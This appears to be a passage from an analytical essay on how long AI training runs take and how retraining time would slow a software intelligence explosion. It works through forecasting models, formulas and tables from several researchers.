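- Mowshowitz thinks users can achieve much of the same effect without changing the parameters, by giving a model notes, past examples and better tools. He adds that companies also invest heavily in training human employees.
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that people learn on the job through something like RL, by noticing what went well and adjusting. On his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking.
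- Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects automated researchers to solve the problem. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032.
- Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suspects that the limitation will last only until somebody finds a trick that removes it, as happened with reasoning.

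In his December essay, Patel rejects answers like Kokotajlo's because he finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for decades. But a researcher can invent a method for giving a system an ability that the researcher lacks, and AI systems can run experiments even if they learn little from each one. Patel's objection is stronger if good research depends on learning from months of experience with a problem.

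Cursor's results support both sides. *AI 2027* imagined developers fine-tuning models on new real-world data weekly and eventually daily, and Cursor already updates Composer more than once a day. Yet each update takes billions of tokens, while a person may need to hear a correction only once. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses as much compute as over 3,000 lifetimes of learning. If models learned as efficiently as people, the length of training runs would matter much less.

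### What still needs a fresh start

Whether a developer can avoid pretraining depends on what it wants to change.

| Change | Can a developer add it late? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Yes | The parameters can stay the same |
| New knowledge, such as more code | Yes | Continued pretraining adds it, with some risk of forgetting |
| Longer texts | Yes | Cursor and DeepSeek both added this after most of pretraining |
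| Layers that guess several tokens ahead | Yes | Cursor trained them on an existing checkpoint |
| Wider layers or more experts | Partly | Copying preserves old abilities, but the result may be worse than a fresh model |
| A new tokenizer | Partly | The model has no embeddings for the new tokens |
| A very different kind of layer | Partly | Many old parameters have no place in the new design |
| A better optimizer or data mix for all of pretraining | No | The earlier steps have already happened |

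The "yes" rows have direct support from language models. The others rest more on reasoning and on OpenAI Five.

Some changes, such as replacing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), are only partly possible without training a new model from scratch. If a new tokenizer turns a word that used to be three tokens into one, a developer can start the new token's embedding at the average of the three old ones. But every layer has learned to work with the old tokens, so the whole model needs further training to adjust. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would have been simplest with a new base model.

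Even when an old base model can be adapted, it becomes less valuable with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer who spent 90 days training a base model can reproduce it on the same cluster in about 30 days a year later, and in about 10 days the year after. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the decline, since some of the improvements also work on the old model.

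Reusing earlier training saves the least when the next model is much larger. If the new model needs ten times as much compute as the last one, keeping all the old training saves at most a tenth of the total, or nine days of a 90-day run. Few developers would risk ending up with a weaker model, as happened with OpenAI Five, for such a small saving.

In May 2026, Cursor was working with SpaceX's AI division to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute, according to The Indian Express. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* later put the increase at ten to twenty times and reported that Cursor wanted the model to be useful beyond coding.

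## Retraining time in models of a software intelligence explosion

AI systems that design their own successors would still have to wait for those successors to train. How much the wait would slow a software intelligence explosion depends partly on how strongly advances in AI would otherwise speed up further advances.

### The feedback loop

Better AI systems speed up AI research, but diminishing returns work against this feedback loop, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

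Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both effects in Forethought's report on software intelligence explosions. In their toy model, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes 75% as long, and all of them together take

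2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

In this model, software becomes infinitely good after eight months, which means that progress accelerates until it reaches a limit the model leaves out. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down.

The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy model, *r* is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 in the slowing one.

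Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put *r* at about 1.2 when AI first automates all AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They count software as doubled when it becomes as useful as running twice as many copies of the old system. Their starting point is an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which they adjust five times:

- They double it, to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
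- They raise it to 4 for prompting, fine-tuning and similar improvements.
- They lower it to 3 because the amount of compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7 because some past improvements worked only on ever larger clusters.
- They lower it to 1.2 because the easiest ideas will be gone by 2030.

Each adjustment is a judgement, and leaving out just the last two would more than double the estimate. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

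### A sixth doubling

In a rough note on retraining for Forethought, Davidson asks how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, and calls this number *N*. His best guess is about five, though it could be as low as two or above ten.

The later paper gives the formula behind this guess. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. At *p* = 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress 23% faster. That gives

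*N* = 1 ÷ (*p* × (1 − 1/*r*)).

*N* is 5.6 when *r* = 2.5, which Davidson and Houlden chose as a typical value for the cases in which progress accelerates at all. At their overall median *r* of 1.2, *N* is 20 and the acceleration is very gradual.

To account for retraining, the note assumes that AI development alternates between research and training, so doubling the overall pace means halving the time for both. Five doublings of software halve the research time. The developer uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the training time. The number of software doublings needed to double the pace, *N*, therefore rises from five to six, and Davidson concludes that acceleration takes about 20% longer.

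The series from the toy model gives the same answer. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, all the doublings together take 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/*N*)) units.

| *N* without retraining | *N* with retraining | Total time without | Total time with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 20 | 21 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 5% |

Retraining therefore matters most in the most extreme scenarios, where software would otherwise have to double only once for the pace of progress to double. With retraining time included, it has to double twice.

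One extra doubling may be too few. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency doubles every six months but that software, measured by its usefulness, doubles every three months. A developer that uses a doubling of training efficiency to shorten a run therefore gives up about two doublings of software. That would raise *N* from five to seven and make the acceleration take 37% longer.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that efficiency gains could be used to shorten training runs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. Frontier developers mostly used such gains to train better models, so their runs did not get shorter.

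### The spreadsheet model

Davidson also simulated the explosion in two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both begin just after a developer has used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. Algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times today's pace, and the number of chips stays fixed.

In the spreadsheet with retraining, half of the chips run AI researchers and the other half train the AI continuously. Better algorithms increase the effective compute from each new FLOP of training, and the AI researchers' productivity grows in proportion to the total effective compute used to train them. In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the chips run AI researchers, and every discovery improves those researchers immediately.

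The table shows how long each simulation takes to reach infinity.

| *N* | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter before it begins, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. He considers one that fast much more plausible if the first run lasts a month or less.

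His own best guess for *N* implies that the explosion would take much longer than ten months. The closest value in the table is 4.3, for which retraining lengthens the explosion from eight months to more than two years.

The note's text and its table of intermediate results are inconsistent. In the text, effective training compute has grown by more than 3 times after 100 days and by 100 times after 200 days, but in the table it has grown by 2.5 and 13 times, respectively.

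A small reconstruction suggests why. Let *R* be total research and *E* total effective training compute, both starting at 1, with time in days. From the note's description,

d*R*/d*t* = *E*/60 and d*E*/d*t* = *R*^*r*/200.

The 60 is the number of days half the cluster would take to double total research if the AI researchers stayed the same. The 200 is the number of days half the cluster would take to repeat the original 100-day run with the original algorithms. With *r* = 1.5, *E* reaches 1.6 on day 60, 2.6 on day 100 and 13 on day 200, and becomes infinite after 15 months. These values nearly match the note's table of intermediate results and its 16-month case.

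With *r* = 2, *E* reaches 3.7 on day 100 and more than 200 on day 200, which is closer to the text. The text also says that algorithms become four times as efficient when total research doubles, which is what *r* = 2 means. Davidson therefore probably wrote the text for one setting and made the table with another. The mismatch does not undermine his main result, since the table of intermediate results agrees with the totals he reports, but it is a reason to treat the exact numbers as approximate, as he does.

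### A gradual start or a sudden one

Davidson estimates that retraining would make a software intelligence explosion take 20% longer in his theoretical analysis and about 200% longer in his spreadsheet with a 100-day first run. He explains that the theoretical analysis assumes developers steadily shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress was ten times as fast as today. The spreadsheet instead starts with progress already ten times as fast but a run of 100 days, as if full automation had come as a surprise.

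Starting the spreadsheet with a 30-day training run brings its results closer to the theory's, as this explanation predicts. The gap between the methods therefore depends mostly on what developers do before AI automates all their research.

Automation seems more likely to be gradual, since AI systems will probably take over most research tasks before they can do all of them. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, the speed-up builds over five years, which would leave developers plenty of time to shorten training runs. But they may not do so. Frontier runs have stayed at about three months since 2023, even though AI progress has sped up.

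Even in the sudden case, a developer would not have to keep doing 100-day training runs. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best run length under the 1/*g* rule would be 1.4 months. At most one run would be too long, because the developer could plan the next one to be shorter.

### A sum that stops at 200 days

All of this assumes that runs can keep getting shorter. Suppose the first run takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total training time is

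100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 days,

however many generations there are. Now suppose that no run can take less than ten days. The first four runs take 187.5 days, and every run after that adds ten more, so the total grows without limit. A floor on run length therefore rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time.

Real software can't improve forever, so it is more useful to ask how long it would take to reach its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI automates AI research. If each generation of AI doubled software efficiency, it would take 20 generations to reach the low estimate and 53 to reach the high one. The table gives the total training time for several floors.

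| Shortest possible run | 20 generations | 53 generations |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 200 days | 200 days |
| 1 day | 211 days | 244 days |
| 10 days | 348 days | 678 days |
| 21 days | 532 days | 3.4 years |
| 167 days | 9.1 years | 24 years |

A minimum retraining time of one day would make almost no practical difference. A minimum of ten days would still allow a millionfold improvement within a year, if research kept up. A minimum of several weeks or more would turn an explosion into something closer to fast, steady progress.

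Halving the length of runs every generation is also much faster than Davidson's best guess. If it takes six doublings of software to halve the length of a run, each run is only 11% shorter than the last. It would then take 20 generations and more than two years of training for runs to shrink from 100 days to ten. A ten-day floor would hardly affect that scenario, because slow acceleration would already be limiting progress.

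Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a more general model. In it, an improvement to AI speeds up later research, and the benefit returns after a delay in a successor system. Whether improvements grow from one cycle to the next depends on a ratio, which can be called *R*\_AI. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow, but however fast research becomes, their growth rate cannot exceed

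ln(*R*\_AI) ÷ delay.

With a ratio of 1.5, the effects take at least 171 days to double if the delay is 100 days, and at least 17 days if it is ten.

Retraining can limit the speed of a feedback loop without determining whether the loop is self-amplifying, because Burtsev's delay does not appear in the condition for growth. The delay also covers everything else between an improvement and its use in later research, including testing and deployment, so shortening the training run alone would not remove it.

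Forethought argues in an essay on data bottlenecks that if a shortage of good data makes every step of an explosion take 50% longer, progress still accelerates, because each step is faster than the one before. In the series above, this delay would raise the total from 200 days to 300. But the argument works only for delays that shrink along with the steps. Adding a fixed ten days to every step makes the total infinite, just as a ten-day floor does.

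### Can runs keep getting shorter?

Davidson's analysis assumes that halving a training run's computation halves its duration. For pretraining, this could hold for quite a while. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figures, the spreadsheet's initial run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take at least six days, and this minimum falls with the square root of compute. A run on the spreadsheet's cluster could therefore shrink from 100 days to about nine hours before latency became the limiting factor.

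Utilization would fall well before that, so halving the computation would no longer halve the time. The developer would have to use more of its efficiency gains for speed and less for better models. That would make the "sixth doubling" harder to achieve but would not impose a fixed limit.

RL on long tasks is more likely to set a minimum training time. With four-hour tasks, 1,000 updates take at least 167 days, or 21 days if they can use rollouts from older models (the last two floors in the table). Halving the computation for each update would not shorten the tasks. If AI systems have to practise on long research projects to become better researchers, some of their most useful training will also be the hardest to speed up.

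Shorter runs might also lose some of the benefit of new algorithms. Some algorithms work better in larger runs, so a developer that cuts training compute may be unable to make up the difference with greater efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. While *A* is well below *T*, a developer can double *A*, halve *T* and get the same capability, just as Davidson assumes. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability is simply *T*². Halving the compute then cuts capability to a quarter, and no better algorithm can restore it.

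Real algorithms are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. Researchers may also have found algorithms that favour large runs because their clusters kept growing, and with a fixed stock of chips they might look for other kinds. But a strong dependence on scale could prevent the explosion altogether, rather than only slow it. The Forethought essay on data suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve *r*. The median estimate would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow down.

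### Retraining from scratch

The spreadsheet with retraining adds new training to all earlier training, so each system keeps the full benefit of its predecessors' training. This assumption is more favorable to the developer than the spreadsheet's name suggests. Ege Erdil made a version in which every new model has to be trained from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this version but gives no results from it.

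The reconstruction above can estimate how much a fresh start would delay the first new model. With *r* = 1.5, continuous training doubles effective training compute in about 80 days. Now suppose the developer starts from scratch, still using half of its chips for research and half for training. If it waits *s* days for better algorithms before starting the run, the new model is ready after

*s* + 400 ÷ (1 + *s*/60)^1.5 days.

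The best choice is to wait about 90 days and then train for about 100, so the model takes 190 days, more than twice as long as with continuous training.

The developer could finish much sooner by using all of its chips for one job at a time. Research on the whole cluster would take about 45 days and training about 50, for a total of 96 days. Starting from scratch would then add only about two weeks compared with continuous training. The calculation covers a single generation and leaves out the time needed to test the new model.

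This result also qualifies a common reply to the retraining objection, which is that research can continue while a model trains. Human researchers can keep thinking while the chips are busy, but AI researchers need chips themselves, and the number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Running AI researchers during a training run therefore uses chips that could have shortened the run. In this example, progress is faster when the chips alternate between research and training than when they are split between the two.

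### Gains without retraining

Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining reasonably models improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and more efficient ways to run a model. Real progress would combine these improvements with new models, so the true figure probably lies between his two results, which are 5 and 16 months when *N* is 3.

These improvements would be most valuable near the start, when a long run would otherwise leave AI researchers working with an unchanged model for months. A technique that runs the same model with half the computation immediately doubles the number of AI researchers. But a developer can get the full gain from each technique only once.

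Eth and Davidson add that a training bottleneck would give AI researchers a strong reason to look for ways around it. They might modify parts of existing systems in new ways, or even design systems directly without any training. This is speculative, since attempts to write intelligence by hand have done far worse than training. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that every alternative to long runs might fail, and that it might be impossible to keep *r* above 1 while making each run shorter than the last.

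New algorithms could also make some retraining harder. Current models learned to use the Transformer from a huge amount of human writing and code about it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, the next generation of models would have no such material to learn from. The Forethought essay predicts that the researchers would write their own examples, which would take computing time, until models could learn new techniques from much less data.

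### Training time in other forecasts

Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion that begins once AI has automated all AI research. In their simulation, 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. From there, their model repeatedly doubles the level of software and calculates how long each doubling takes, while *r* gradually falls to zero as software approaches its limits.

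One variant includes retraining. If the time for each doubling would normally change by a factor of 2^*x*, the variant uses

2^(*x*/(1 + |*x*|))

instead. When progress is speeding up, this is the same as raising *N* by one. With *r* = 2.5, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, compared with 88% without retraining.

| Progress within one year, at recent rates | Probability without retraining | Probability with retraining |
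|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 17% | 19% |

Surprisingly, retraining makes rapid progress slightly more likely in these results. The difference may be chance, since the probabilities come from random simulations. It may also arise because the variant assumes that developers lengthen their runs when progress is slowing down, which softens the slowdown. With *r* = 0.4, each doubling takes 24% longer than the last in the variant and 37% longer without retraining. Even in simulations where progress speeds up at first, it eventually slows down as software nears its limits.

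The small effect is weaker evidence than it looks. The variant changes only how the pace of progress develops after the initial speed-up, because Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of that speed-up already allows for training time. An eightfold speed-up would make training efficiency double about every 23 days, so a 90-day run would finish with algorithms roughly 16 times less efficient than the newest ones. Progress in the model is smooth from one doubling to the next, so the model can't represent AI researchers waiting three months to benefit from better algorithms. Davidson's spreadsheet with a 100-day run comes closer to representing this delay, and retraining has a much larger effect in it.

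Davidson and Houlden also compare their results with *AI 2027*, whose median forecast, by their reading, allows eight months between AI that codes better than any human and a superintelligent AI researcher. They estimate that this amounts to six years of progress at recent rates, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. *AI 2027* relies more than their model does on estimates of how long human researchers would need without AI help. Any forecast that starts from human research time has to account for training separately, because speeding up research does not shorten training runs by the same factor. Eight months fits only two consecutive 100-day runs, so progress that fast would need shorter runs, very large gains from each run, or major improvements without a new run.

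Training time matters less to forecasts over longer timescales. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI speeds up several kinds of research and higher output funds more of it. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. A three-month wait for retraining would matter little for most of that period, but it would matter near the end, when each doubling takes only days.

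Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities and requires the result to exceed 1:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the capability gain, measured on Epoch AI's index, at 6.5. Acceleration can then sustain itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and colleagues consider even that figure too high, but expect the productivity gain per point to rise as models improve.

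Their list of possible bottlenecks includes labour, data and several uses of computing power, but not the length of a training run, because in their model better algorithms raise capability immediately. Like the ratio in Burtsev's model, the condition determines whether progress is self-reinforcing, and the training delay affects only its speed. If the gain per point rose from 9% to 16%, the condition would hold whether the next model took a week or a year to train.
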